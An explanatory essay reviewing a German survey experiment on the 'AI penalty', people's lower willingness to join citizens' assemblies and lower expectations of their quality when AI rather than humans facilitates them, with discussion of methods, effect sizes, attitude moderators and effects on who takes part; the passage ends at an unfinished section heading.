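# Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch on the "AI penalty" in political deliberation

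## Why ask whether people would join a discussion that AI helps to run?

The "AI penalty" in political deliberation means that people are less willing to join an organised political discussion, and expect it to be of lower quality, when they learn that AI rather than people will help to run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) reported this penalty in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, based on a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. They warned that it could open a new gap between those who take part in political discussions and those who stay away. Andreas Jungherr is a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, and Adrian Rauchfleisch is a communication scholar at National Taiwan University. They have also written together about AI in election campaigns and what the public expects of AI.

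### Mini-publics and the people who decline

Deliberation here means organised discussion in which citizens exchange reasons about a public question, often to advise the people who will decide it and sometimes to decide it themselves. Much of it takes place in mini-publics, which are groups of citizens usually drawn by lot to mirror the population. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. The names vary, but the *FAQ* of Mehr Demokratie ("More Democracy"), a German association, lists four features that all the formats share: participants are chosen by lottery, they discuss a political subject, they talk in small groups, and they hand over results at the end, usually recommendations.

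The format has spread widely. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected more than 800 cases of representative deliberation since 1971, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). Germany has held over 400 citizens' assemblies, and organisers there launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

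A mini-public has no mandate from voters. The case for heeding it is that its members resemble the public, so their conclusions should be roughly what the public would reach with the same time and evidence. But the lottery only decides who is invited. Nobody has to accept, as Jacquet (2017) points out in *Explaining non-participation*, and uptake has ranged from 1% to 30% of the targeted population. According to Kübler and Rochat (2024), in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, the first response to invitations is usually well below 10%, and better-educated and politically active people tend to be overrepresented even after organisers have tried to correct for it. The Lisbon Citizens' Assembly did not stratify its selection or reserve seats, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* shows that its participants leaned towards white-collar jobs and longer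 schooling.

When one kind of person stays away from a mini-public, that person's concerns can go unheard. American evidence on political activity in general suggests that those who stay away want different things from those who come. Writing in *The American Prospect* after the 1996 election, Kay Lehman Schlozman and co-authors compared what richer and poorer citizens raised when they took part in politics. The poorer group was more than twice as likely to bring up basic needs such as jobs, housing and health, but sent less than a quarter as many political messages per person. None of the disadvantaged activists who took a clear policy position asked for less attention to those needs. Officials nevertheless heard more calls from the advantaged to cut social programmes than from the disadvantaged to expand them.

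### What AI would do in a deliberation

Good deliberation takes a lot of staff. Practitioners usually split participants into groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator (the word covers any person or AI system that carries out supporting tasks). Large online consultations also produce too much text. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, brought in 1.9 million submissions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gather proposals for AI to do some of this work by summarising contributions, mapping the arguments, marking where people agree, checking factual claims, translating between participants, and aggregating their opinions into a collective view.

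Several of these uses already exist. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of the 2026 report, describes the Conference on the Future of Europe, where automatic translation let people contribute in all 24 official EU languages. In Cambridge, England, the council's consultation team estimated that an AI tool had halved the time they needed to analyse residents' comments. In Chile in 2021, 514 people discussed pensions and healthcare over three days on a Stanford University platform, where an automated facilitator shared out speaking time. The OECD says most government uses are still one-off efforts or pilots.

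Jungherr and Rauchfleisch divide such systems into two classes. Curational or analytic systems sort, rank, group or hide what participants have written, much as a recommendation algorithm orders a social media feed. Generative systems create or change content by writing summaries, translating comments, polishing their tone or speaking through an avatar. Suppose a town asks for views on a new bypass and gets 3,000 comments. A ranking system may leave a resident's comment unchanged but put it where nobody looks, while a summarising system may carry the resident's point to every reader in words the resident didn't choose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the two classes may affect people's sense of autonomy and authenticity differently, but their experiment describes tasks rather than technologies, so it cannot separate their effects.

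### Why a better discussion could have fewer takers

Much of the research behind these hopes looks at what happens once people are taking part. Tessler and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that participants often preferred group statements written by AI to those written by human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not dispute this finding, but they object to the conclusion some people draw from it, that AI improves deliberation. Such experiments typically require people to take part or give them an incentive to do so, whereas people invited to a real assembly can decline. They decide before seeing the AI do anything, based on the information in the invitation and what they already think about AI.

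An AI facilitator could improve the discussion for everyone who comes and still reduce the number who come. Suppose 1,000 people are invited. With human facilitators, 100 accept and rate the discussion 5 out of 7. With AI, 80 accept and rate it 5.5. A study of only the participants would show higher ratings, but whether the assembly is better off also depends on who the missing 20 are, and the study would have no data on them.

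The logic is hard to fault, but it only shows that the loss is possible. For it to happen, people have to know about the AI and be put off by that knowledge. They will often know, since the OECD advises governments to be transparent about AI in participation in order to prevent public resistance. If Jungherr and Rauchfleisch are right, that openness will make people less willing to accept an invitation, which is awkward for organisers who have good reasons to be open anyway. AI could also increase participation. Translation lets in people whom a single-language assembly shuts out, and cheaper facilitation might pay for more assemblies. Overall participation would not necessarily fall, even if people were less willing to accept each invitation.

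Their other reason is that an AI intermediary could help a discussion find decent answers to shared problems but weaken the voice and recognition it gives people. Theorists of deliberative democracy value deliberation partly for each of these. Voice means a chance to speak for oneself, and recognition means standing as someone whose view the process has to take seriously. If a system condenses a participant's objection, or sets how prominently others see it, the participant may well feel that no person has listened. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also raise general worries about AI that could affect how people view its use here, including biases that models learn from data, opaque choices by developers about how a model should behave, and corporate, often foreign, control of the technology.

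If AI weakened participants' voice, that would be a harm even if everyone took part, and it would give people an understandable reason to stay away. But this effect is still a prediction, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch take from political theorists. People might equally feel better heard by a system that reads every comment than by a facilitator who reads a sample.

### Two older accounts of who takes part

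To tell whether AI affects participation, one has to know what drives participation without it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch start from the civic voluntarism model, which Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady developed in the 1990s. They based it on a survey of more than 15,000 Americans and longer interviews with 2,517 of them. According to the model, roughly, people take part in politics when they are able to, want to and are asked to.

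People's ability to take part in politics depends on their resources, which Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, define as time, money and civic skills (the capacity to communicate and organise). Not all of these are tied to social class. Schlozman and co-authors found in *The American Prospect* that free time had no relation to income and depended instead on things like having a job or small children. People must also want to take part, which depends on psychological engagement: interest in politics, attachment to a party, and political efficacy, the sense that one can understand and influence politics.

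In their March 2025 preprint, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain how they turn the model into survey questions. They use income as a measure of money, full-time work and young children as signs of a shortage of time, and education and past political activity as measures of skills. They don't separately measure being asked to take part, which is reasonable in a survey that presents everyone with the same hypothetical opportunity.

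Deliberation might still attract different people than rallies and campaigns do. In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues argued that researchers had been studying who deliberates when they should study who is willing to, because people's current habits are a poor guide to how they would respond to a better opportunity. They were arguing mainly against the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who held that most Americans dislike politics and get involved only to keep corrupt politicians in check.

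In a 2006 survey that described a hypothetical session, 83% of respondents expressed at least some interest in joining. Younger people, racial minorities and people on lower incomes were more willing than others, which reverses the usual pattern for political participation. People who were more interested in politics were also more willing, as were those with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking more. Neblo and colleagues randomly varied the description of the session. A $25 payment or the presence of the respondent's member of Congress made the session more attractive, but meeting online rather than face to face made no detectable difference.

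The researchers then invited people to real online sessions with members of Congress. Of those invited, 65% agreed in principle, and 34% of the people the researchers then assigned to a session attended. Among those who had agreed, political efficacy was the only clear predictor of attendance, which otherwise looked largely random. This strengthens the case for studying willingness, since most of the systematic differences in who takes part seem to arise when people accept or decline.

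Willingness to accept a real invitation had different predictors from willingness to accept a hypothetical one. For the real invitation, need for cognition had no statistically significant effect, and employment, which had not mattered for the hypothetical one, lowered willingness considerably. The comparison is not exact, because the samples and the sets of predictors differed somewhat. It is still directly relevant to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who adapted their willingness question from the hypothetical version.

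### Why AI might not be just another tool

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect that AI could affect people's willingness to join a discussion even if moving it online does not. Earlier digital additions, such as comment threads, video and informal chat channels, left people in charge of the exchange. An AI system can act with a degree of autonomy, and participants may encounter it as a go-between or even as a conversation partner. This shifts some agency from people to software, and those who value the human side of deliberation may see it as an intruder.

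For this reason, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that ordinary models of technology acceptance fall short, and they want to add people's specific perceptions of AI and the social meanings they attach to it. The standard model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, explains the uptake of a technology by how useful and easy to use people believe it to be. But someone could find an AI summary useful and still object to a machine having any part in a political meeting. Acceptance models also deal mostly with people who decide for themselves whether to use a tool, whereas in a mini-public the organiser decides for everybody. However, the survey did not measure ease of use, so it cannot show that the older kind of model would have predicted any worse.

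What the authors do measure is people's view of technology in general, the benefits and risks they see in AI for society, their experience of using it, and their anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as humour, consciousness or morals to AI. In other settings, people with that tendency have been more open to technology and less critical of it. The published paper draws all this together in three expectations:

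1. AI facilitation will lower both willingness to participate and expected deliberative quality, compared with human facilitation. This is the AI penalty.
2. The size of the penalty will vary with people's experience of AI and with their attitudes to AI and to technology more broadly.
3. Established predictors of participation in deliberation will work in much the same way with or without AI.

These condense a longer list that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered before they ran the survey and included in the preprint. The first item was originally an open question about whether people react differently to human and AI facilitators, with no predicted direction. In the hypotheses about attitudes, however, they predicted that people would respond more favourably to AI if they saw more benefits in it, had used it more or anthropomorphised it, and less favourably if they saw more risks.

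## How was the AI penalty measured, and how large is it?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested these expectations in an online survey in Germany between 11 and 18 February 2025. They asked respondents to react to discussions that differed only in who helped to run them. The polling company Ipsos recruited respondents from its online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education so that the sample would resemble the adult population. After 97 people were removed for failing at least two of three attention checks, 1,850 respondents remained.

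The sample closely matches official statistics on the four quota characteristics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report, for example, that 31% of the people interviewed had a high level of education, against 30% in the population. The population figures behind the quotas stop at age 75, and only about 2% of the people interviewed were older, so the oldest Germans are mostly missing. The quotas also don't correct for differences in how comfortable people are with computers, and everyone in an online panel is comfortable enough to fill in surveys there. If such people are also more relaxed about AI, the penalty could be larger among all Germans than in the sample.

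### What respondents read and answered

Each respondent read six vignettes, short descriptions in which the experimenter varies one detail at random. Each vignette described one supporting task in a deliberation. The researchers drew the six at random from a set of twelve, then randomly selected three to name AI as the facilitator and three to name humans. The twelve tasks form four groups.

| Group | Tasks |
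|---|---|
| Recruitment and selection | Choosing a balanced set of participants; identifying topics |
| Information and argument processing | Summarising contributions; highlighting key arguments; mapping arguments and areas of agreement; aggregating opinions |
| Discussion moderation | Checking facts; flagging disruptive behaviour; analysing tone and authenticity |
| Discussion facilitation | Adding game-like features; translating; presenting opposing views through role-play |

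In English translation, the AI version of the summarising vignette begins "AI tools can summarize contributions and information" and adds that this helps participants to get an overview and assess the material. The human version only replaces "AI tools" with "Human moderators". Ten of the twelve vignettes follow this pattern exactly. The translation vignette contrasts AI-powered tools with human translators. In the role-play vignette, AI agents "simulate" other perspectives, while humans "provide" them, and this difference in wording alone could make the AI sound less genuine.

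All the vignettes describe the task as useful, and several include a promise that it will make the discussion more inclusive or transparent. The promise is the same whether AI or humans carry out the task, so a respondent who rated the AI version lower either didn't believe the promise or had some other objection.

After each vignette came a question about willingness to participate. It asked respondents to imagine having the chance to join such a session: "how interested do you think you would be in doing so?" Answers ran from 1 ("not at all interested") to 7 ("extremely interested"). Respondents then said, also on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with five statements about the process:

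- It makes it difficult for people like me to get their voices heard.
- It makes it easy to identify the best policy solution.
- It ensures a fair discussion and policy process.
- I trust it.
- It leaves room for a plurality of views.

Expected deliberative quality is the average of the responses to the five statements, with the first reversed. Averaging is reasonable, since people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worried that AI might help a discussion find good solutions while weakening people's voice, and the list has a statement about each. But they report AI's effect only on the average, so readers can't tell whether voice suffered more than problem-solving.

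### Six answers from each person

The survey's 1,850 respondents each gave six ratings of willingness and six of quality, for a total of 11,100 of each. Someone who finds politics dull will probably give six low ratings, and these should not be counted as the views of six different people. Some tasks may also appeal more than others no matter who does them.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore used a multilevel model, a regression that gives every person and every task a separate baseline and then estimates how much ratings change when the vignette mentions AI. Suppose one respondent gives sessions with human facilitators an average rating of 6 and sessions with AI 5.7, while another gives them 2.3 and 2. The second respondent is much less keen on deliberation, but the AI label lowers both respondents' ratings by 0.3 points, which is the effect the model estimates. Comparing people with themselves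 removes a lot of noise.

The model also includes respondents' attitudes to AI, which the next section discusses. It measures each attitude relative to its average, so the main estimate is the penalty for a person with average views. One technical weakness is that the model lets baselines differ freely between people but assumes that their reactions to AI differ only with the attitudes in the survey. If reactions also vary for other reasons, the margins of error will be somewhat too small. That would hardly matter for the average penalty, which would still be far from zero if its margin of error were twice as wide.

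### The size of the penalty

| | With human facilitators | With AI | Effect of AI in scale points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to participate: share above the midpoint | 47.44% | 40.02% | −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26) |
| Expected deliberative quality: share above the midpoint | 56.90% | 47.53% | −0.29 (−0.32 to −0.26) |

If organisers described a session to 1,000 people, about 474 would lean towards joining with human facilitators and about 400 with AI facilitators. That is 74 fewer, a drop of roughly one in six. About 94 fewer would expect the discussion to be good if AI facilitated it. These figures reflect stated interest, and far fewer people turn up to real assemblies, so the drop of 74 is not a forecast of how many acceptances an organiser would lose.

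The penalty looks more modest in scale points. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average, was 1.98 points for willingness and 1.29 for quality. The penalty was therefore about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.23 for quality. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, an effect of 0.2 is small. A small shift can still move many people across the midpoint, because average willingness was 3.95, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. The shares are also a little crude, since they count a drop from 5 to 4 but not one from 7 to 5.

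Researchers already use need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, to explain who wants to deliberate. In the same model, two people one standard deviation apart on this trait differ in willingness by about 0.27 points. So the choice between AI and human facilitators matters about as much as a sizeable difference in this trait.

### Which tasks put people off

Respondents were especially reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, for example by summarising contributions, mapping arguments or aggregating opinions. Many researchers think AI is most promising for these tasks. But respondents rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking. This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who judged in 2025 that AI was arguably less suited to establishing facts than to processing information or mapping arguments.

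Perhaps it matters whose words the AI is handling. Participants may fear that a system that summarises their discussion or aggregates their opinions will misrepresent them, whereas a fact-checker compares claims with outside evidence. Summarising can't be the whole objection, because the fact-checking vignette also has the facilitator "summarize material". This explanation would fit Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's worry about voice, but the vignettes differ in too many other ways to test it.

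This pattern is uncertain. Each task has only 461 to 464 ratings per version, so the difference in willingness has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way, nearly as large as the average penalty. A task with exactly the average penalty would fail to reach statistical significance more than a third of the time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also corrected for making many comparisons at once, which reduces false positives but makes real differences even harder to detect. People may well mind AI fact-checking a little, even if the survey didn't show it.

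### The reasons people gave

In the published paper, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also examine why people were unwilling. At the end of the survey, they put an open question to the 761 respondents (41% of the sample) who had rated their interest in at least one AI session as 1 or 2. Of these, 45% cited distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that the penalty is primarily due to fundamental concerns about whether AI is a trustworthy and desirable partner in deliberation.

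The answers do not support so strong a conclusion. At least 42% of the group mentioned neither reason. Some of the 761 may have rated sessions with human facilitators just as low because they have no time or no interest in politics, and their ratings would not contribute to the penalty. Respondents had also read three vignettes about AI and three about humans before answering the question, so AI was an obvious thing to mention. Comparing their reasons with those of people who turned down sessions with human facilitators would be more informative.

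OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into categories. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including the larger GPT-4o, on similar material. The models sorted 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys, and the researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its sorting into 22 categories matched that of human experts. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 without special training and 0.87 after training on answers that the experts had already sorted. It did very well on common, clear-cut reasons such as payment or fun, and badly on catch-all categories such as "other".

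Distrust of AI and a preference for humans are fairly clear categories, so the percentages are probably roughly right. But an answer like "a machine won't understand what I mean" could fit either category, and a model that always put such answers in the same one would distort the split between them. Consistent errors like this can bias results even when a model and human coders mostly agree, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

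### Would a different design give a different answer?

Each respondent saw both AI and human facilitators (a within-subjects design). This made the experiment's purpose easy to guess after two or three vignettes. Someone who has just read about a human facilitator may notice what the AI version lacks and rate it lower than if they had seen it alone. But people who like to be consistent may give similar sessions similar ratings, which would shrink the gap between AI and human facilitators.

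Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show when such carryover distorts a result, using the simplest case of two versions in random order. Boredom that lowers everyone's second rating by the same amount cancels out, but contrast between the versions does not. Suppose the true penalty is 0.20, but people rate the AI version 0.1 lower when they see it after the human version, and the human version 0.1 higher when they see it after the AI version. The gap is then 0.20 in the first ratings and 0.40 in the second, so the average penalty is 0.30. The calculation is more complicated with six vignettes, but contrast can distort the result in the same way.

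Tests of whether this happens have had mixed results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans. Effects were about 20% smaller on average when researchers measured the same person's opinion twice. In the three experiments where people saw both versions, effects were an estimated 15% smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of those three, about where to locate an opioid addiction clinic, the effect was three-quarters larger in one of the three samples. McDonald and Hanmer (2025), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found larger effects in two survey experiments when the same people responded to more than one argument, apparently because they could then revise their views.

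None of these experiments concerned AI facilitators, so they can't show whether the German figure is too high, too low or about right. A shrinkage of 15% would put the true penalty nearer 0.35. Contrast seems unlikely to account for the whole penalty, because the distortion would have to be as large as the measured effect.

The existing data could narrow this down. As Liu and Zhang point out, the first round of a within-subjects experiment is still a valid between-subjects experiment, because each person has seen only one version. If the six vignettes came in random order, about 925 people who saw an AI vignette first could be compared with about 925 who saw a human one first. The margin of error would be about 0.18 points, which is wide but small enough to detect a penalty of 0.30. This comparison would also be closer to real life, where people don't receive an invitation to an assembly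 with AI alongside one without it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch have made their data available, but their paper does not report this comparison.

The preregistration matters more for some results than for others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered the average effect as an open question but called it an expectation in the published paper, which makes the result look more like a successful prediction than it was. The change of wording doesn't weaken the estimates, which are the same in the preprint and the article and lie far from zero. The authors call the comparison between tasks exploratory, and with so few ratings per task it is best treated as an idea to test in a larger study.

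Another objection is that the vignettes describe what the AI does but don't name a particular system. "AI tools" could bring to mind a chatbot, a spam filter or something from a film, and the survey doesn't show which of these respondents disliked. The vignettes also don't mention whether anyone checks the AI's work. The survey compared AI with humans, and people might react more mildly to AI that assists human staff, as it did in Cambridge. A human also isn't always a realistic alternative. An assembly that can't afford interpreters has to choose between machine translation and no translation, and none of the vignettes included that choice.

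Jungherr and Rauchfleisch defend the bare descriptions as realistic, because most people who receive a real invitation won't have seen AI used in a deliberation either. This is a good answer to the complaint that respondents never tried the technology, but a less convincing defence of the exact size of the penalty. A real invitation also gives the topic, the date, the organiser and perhaps a fee, any of which may matter more to the reader than who writes the summaries, while the vignettes gave respondents little else to react to. They suggest testing whether the penalty shrinks when people get a real invitation with more information about what the AI will do.

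## Does AI create a new divide over who takes part?

The penalty of 0.30 points is an average, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that willingness falls more among people with a low opinion of AI. If everyone's willingness fell equally, an organiser could send out more invitations and still get roughly the same mix of people. With an uneven drop, AI facilitation would filter participants by their beliefs about AI before the discussion starts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, meaning a systematic difference between groups in who takes part, and write that it "cuts across" the familiar gaps in education and social background.

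### Who minds AI, and how much

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured views of AI with five statements about its benefits, such as economic growth and better government planning, and five about its risks, such as job losses and the manipulation of voters. They also asked how often people used AI at work and in their free time, and how far they attributed human qualities to it. For each attitude they then estimated an interaction effect, which is how much the effect of the AI label changes with each additional point on the attitude's scale from 1 to 7.

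The table shows these effects and how each attitude relates to willingness to take part in the two kinds of session. The figures for each kind of session assume that human facilitation is the model's baseline, which is the natural reading of the preprint's results.

| One point higher on | Willingness, human facilitators | Willingness, AI facilitators | Interaction effect, willingness | Interaction effect, expected quality |
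|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benefits | +0.200 | +0.274 | +0.074 | +0.104 |
| AI risks | +0.075 | −0.050 | −0.125 | −0.139 |
| AI experience | +0.115 | +0.150 | +0.035 | +0.004 |
| Anthropomorphism | +0.002 | +0.102 | +0.100 | +0.118 |
| Technology benefits | +0.213 | +0.215 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Technology risks | +0.020 | +0.017 | −0.003 | +0.002 |

For each point on the scale, perceived risk makes the largest difference to the penalty. General views of technology make no detectable difference, so people who find gadgets stressful don't seem to mind AI facilitators more than others do. This supports Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's view that attitudes to AI need their own explanation.

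The same pattern holds for the expected quality of the discussion, except that experience with AI has no effect on it. Frequent users of AI seem slightly less reluctant to join but no more confident that the discussion will be good. The effect of experience on willingness is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.065, so this difference is weak evidence for any conclusion.

### Two illustrative people

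For someone with average attitudes towards AI, the AI penalty lowers willingness to take part by 0.30 points. A person one standard deviation more favourable than average on all four AI attitudes scores 1.35 points higher on benefits, 1.33 lower on risks, 1.66 higher on experience and 1.54 higher on anthropomorphism. Multiplying each distance by its interaction effect gives 0.10 for benefits, 0.17 for risks, 0.06 for experience and 0.15 for anthropomorphism, or 0.48 in total. This person would be about 0.18 points more willing to take part with AI than without it. Someone equally far in the sceptical direction would be about 0.77 points less willing.

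Both profiles are illustrative, since few people will be that far from average on all four attitudes at once. A change of one standard deviation in any single attitude does not remove the penalty. Lower perceived risk reduces it most, to −0.13. A person who gave the highest possible score for AI's benefits, but was average otherwise, would have a penalty of about −0.06, and someone who used AI "very often" would have one of −0.15.

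Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore go too far when they write that people who are favourable to AI, or familiar with it, treat the two kinds of session alike or even prefer AI. By these estimates, that isn't true of people who merely use AI a lot, though it may be true of people who combine several favourable attitudes.

It is also unclear whether changing someone's mind about AI would change their willingness to take part. The researchers could randomly assign the AI label but not people's attitudes toward AI. People who see great risks in AI may also distrust government or large companies, and that distrust, rather than their views on AI, could make them wary of an assembly that uses it.

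### The gap that was already there

People who like AI were more willing to take part even when humans ran the session. Each extra point on perceived benefits is associated with a 0.200-point increase in willingness to join a session with human facilitators, and AI raises this to 0.274. The gap in willingness between the two illustrative people is about 0.73 points with human facilitators and 1.68 with AI. In this example, AI more than doubles an existing gap, which is serious but not quite a new divide.

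People who see more risk in AI are slightly more willing than others to join sessions run by humans (+0.075 per point) and slightly less willing to join those run by AI (−0.050). AI therefore reverses a small imbalance in who is willing to take part. An organiser who looked only at AI-run sessions would see a weak link between worry and reluctance, but would miss that worried people are more willing than others to join when humans run the sessions.

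Some of the existing gap may arise because some survey respondents tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. This habit would make perceived benefits and perceived risks both appear to rise with willingness to take part, as they do here. The interaction effects are less vulnerable to this problem because they rest on the difference between the ratings the same people gave to AI and to humans.

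### What else predicts willingness

As expected, willingness to take part rose with the familiar psychological predictors, by 0.125 points for each point of political interest and by 0.199 for each point of need for cognition. A difference of one standard deviation in political interest changes willingness by about 0.22 points. This is somewhat larger than the effect of perceived AI risk on the AI penalty, which changes by 0.17 points for the same difference.

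Resources, which the civic voluntarism model treats as central, had much less effect on willingness to take part. Income, a university degree, young children at home and past political activity had no detectable effect. Full-time workers were 0.16 points more willing than others, though they presumably have less free time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that money and time matter little here because stating an interest requires neither, and that they would matter more if people had to give up a weekend. This explanation fits the earlier American study by Neblo and colleagues, in which employment lowered willingness only once the invitation was real.

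Willingness to take part fell by 0.008 points per year of age, though the paper gives age less attention. At that rate, a 70-year-old would be about 0.32 points less willing than an otherwise similar 30-year-old, a gap as large as the average AI penalty.

The result for education is easy to overinterpret. The model compares graduates with non-graduates who have the same political interest, need for cognition and views of AI. If education makes people more interested in politics, and that interest makes them more willing to take part, this effect is counted under interest, not education. The researchers also grouped together everyone without a degree, 77% of the sample.

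These estimates also pool the ratings of human and AI sessions, so they can't show whether income or political interest works the same way with and without AI, which the authors' third expectation was about.

### Does the divide cut across education and class?

The same gap affects the claim that the divide cuts across older ones, because the reported models include no interaction between the AI label and education, age or gender. The penalty could be twice as large among people who left school early, and these models would not show it. The claim could also be true in a weaker sense, if favourable and unfavourable views of AI were spread evenly through society, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge they don't know how these views are distributed.

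Other researchers were asking Germans about this at the same time. Schlude, Harles and colleagues (2025), in *Ergebnisbericht zum bidt-Digitalbarometer 2025*, surveyed 9,031 people aged 14 and over between January and March 2025, including 1,400 by telephone to reach those who rarely or never go online. Views of AI differed clearly by schooling:

| Level of schooling | AI's opportunities outweigh its risks | Its risks outweigh its opportunities | Have used generative AI |
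|---|---|---|---|
| Low (lowest secondary certificate or none) | 12% | 32% | 16% |
| Middle | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| High (qualified for higher education) | 29% | 19% | 59% |

About half of each group thought that opportunities and risks balanced out, so Jungherr and Rauchfleisch are right to the extent that schooling is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. But the groups lean in different directions. In the extreme case where everyone who thinks the risks outweigh the opportunities turned down an assembly because of AI, the assembly would lose 32% of the people with the least schooling and 19% of those with the most. Mini-publics already attract too many well-educated people, and AI would make that worse.

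Older Germans were also more negative. Schlude and colleagues found that 30% of people under 30 thought the opportunities outweighed the risks, compared with 15% of those aged 65 to 79. Age may explain some of the difference by schooling, because older Germans more often left school with a basic certificate. In a telephone survey of 2,013 people from the same months, Cousseran, Lauber and colleagues (2025), in *Kompass*, also found more negative views among older people, but the differences shrank once they accounted for how much people used digital media. Digital media use therefore helps to explain the age gap, but an assembly that discouraged people who seldom use digital media from taking part would still have too few older members.

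The pattern also appears outside Germany. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that younger people, men and the better educated tend to be more positive about AI in every field it covers. More recent American figures fit this pattern only partly. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Men were twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect (22% against 11%), and people with upper incomes were more likely to expect one than those with lower incomes (23% against 14%).

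The age pattern was the reverse of the German one, however. Among Americans under 30, 48% expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those 65 and over, even though the younger group was much more likely to use chatbots. The questions differ and the German data are a year older, so it isn't clear whether the two countries really differ or young people's views have become more negative. Either way, an organiser can't assume that people who use AI are comfortable with it.

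Americans' overall attitude toward AI has changed little. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

On this evidence, the new divide would partly deepen old ones. Beliefs about AI vary widely within every social group, but in Germany sceptics are more common among people with less schooling, whom assemblies already struggle to recruit. Anyone could use the experiment's public data to add the missing interaction terms and check whether the penalty is also larger among people with less schooling.

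### What a mini-public would lose

To estimate how much AI facilitation would change a mini-public's membership, we can divide the respondents into a half that is more worried about AI's risks and a half that is less worried, with the same attitudes otherwise. The average penalty of 0.30 points lowered the share of interested people by 7.4 percentage points, so one scale point corresponds to roughly 25 percentage points. At that rate, the more worried half would supply about 52 of every 100 interested people with human facilitators and 48 with AI. The shift would probably be larger in practice, because worried people are likely to see fewer benefits too.

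A difference of four seats in a hundred matters more when an assembly is discussing the regulation of AI, police use of facial recognition or automation at work than when it is discussing a road bypass, where it may hardly matter. On the AI-related subjects, the missing people would have argued for a particular side, so an assembly on AI policy that used AI facilitators could lose some of the critics it most needed to hear.

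Outsiders might notice their absence. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) showed people in the UK pairs of invented assembly members and asked which one would represent them better. For an assembly on climate change, sharing the respondent's level of concern about the climate mattered more than matching their age, gender, education or any other demographic trait. Only party affiliation, when the researchers included it, mattered more. If people judge an assembly on AI in the same way, a balanced mix of ages and regions won't reassure those who find nobody in it who shares their view of AI.

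### Can selection put it right?

A lottery can't solve the problem on its own, because the people invited choose whether to accept. Organisers therefore usually add a second step, in which an algorithm selects the panel. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that those who accept form a pool, typically a very skewed one, and report characteristics such as age and education. The algorithm then picks a panel from the pool that meets quotas for those characteristics.

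Quotas for the usual characteristics might indirectly balance attitudes to AI, since those attitudes vary with age and schooling. Kalayci and colleagues tested this idea with concern about the climate. They treated 1,151 survey respondents as a pool, drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of several sets of rules, and measured how far each panel's mix of views was from the pool's. When panels were chosen purely at random, an average of about 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of concern to match the pool. Quotas for seven demographic characteristics left that average at 3.8. Adding party affiliation lowered it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. A direct quota for climate concern lowered it to 1.4.

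Attitudes to AI would probably behave the same way, given how much they vary within each level of schooling. The real problem would also be harder than the simulated one, because Kalayci and colleagues aimed to match panels to a pool in which everyone was available, whereas AI facilitation would skew the pool itself. An education quota would then bring in the right number of people with little schooling, but mostly those who were comfortable with AI.

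Organisers could ask volunteers for their views on AI and set quotas based on the answers. They would need reliable figures for how common each view is in the whole population, which no census provides, and volunteers might adjust their answers to improve their chances of selection. A quota would ensure that some sceptics took part, but organisers could choose only from sceptics who had volunteered despite the AI, and those are probably the ones who object to it least.

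## Does the penalty appear elsewhere, and what should organisers do?

A year after their German survey, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether people also object to AI in conversations with a political campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), they found that AI lowered people's opinion of such a conversation but, on average, did not reduce their willingness to have it.

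### When a campaign sends a chatbot

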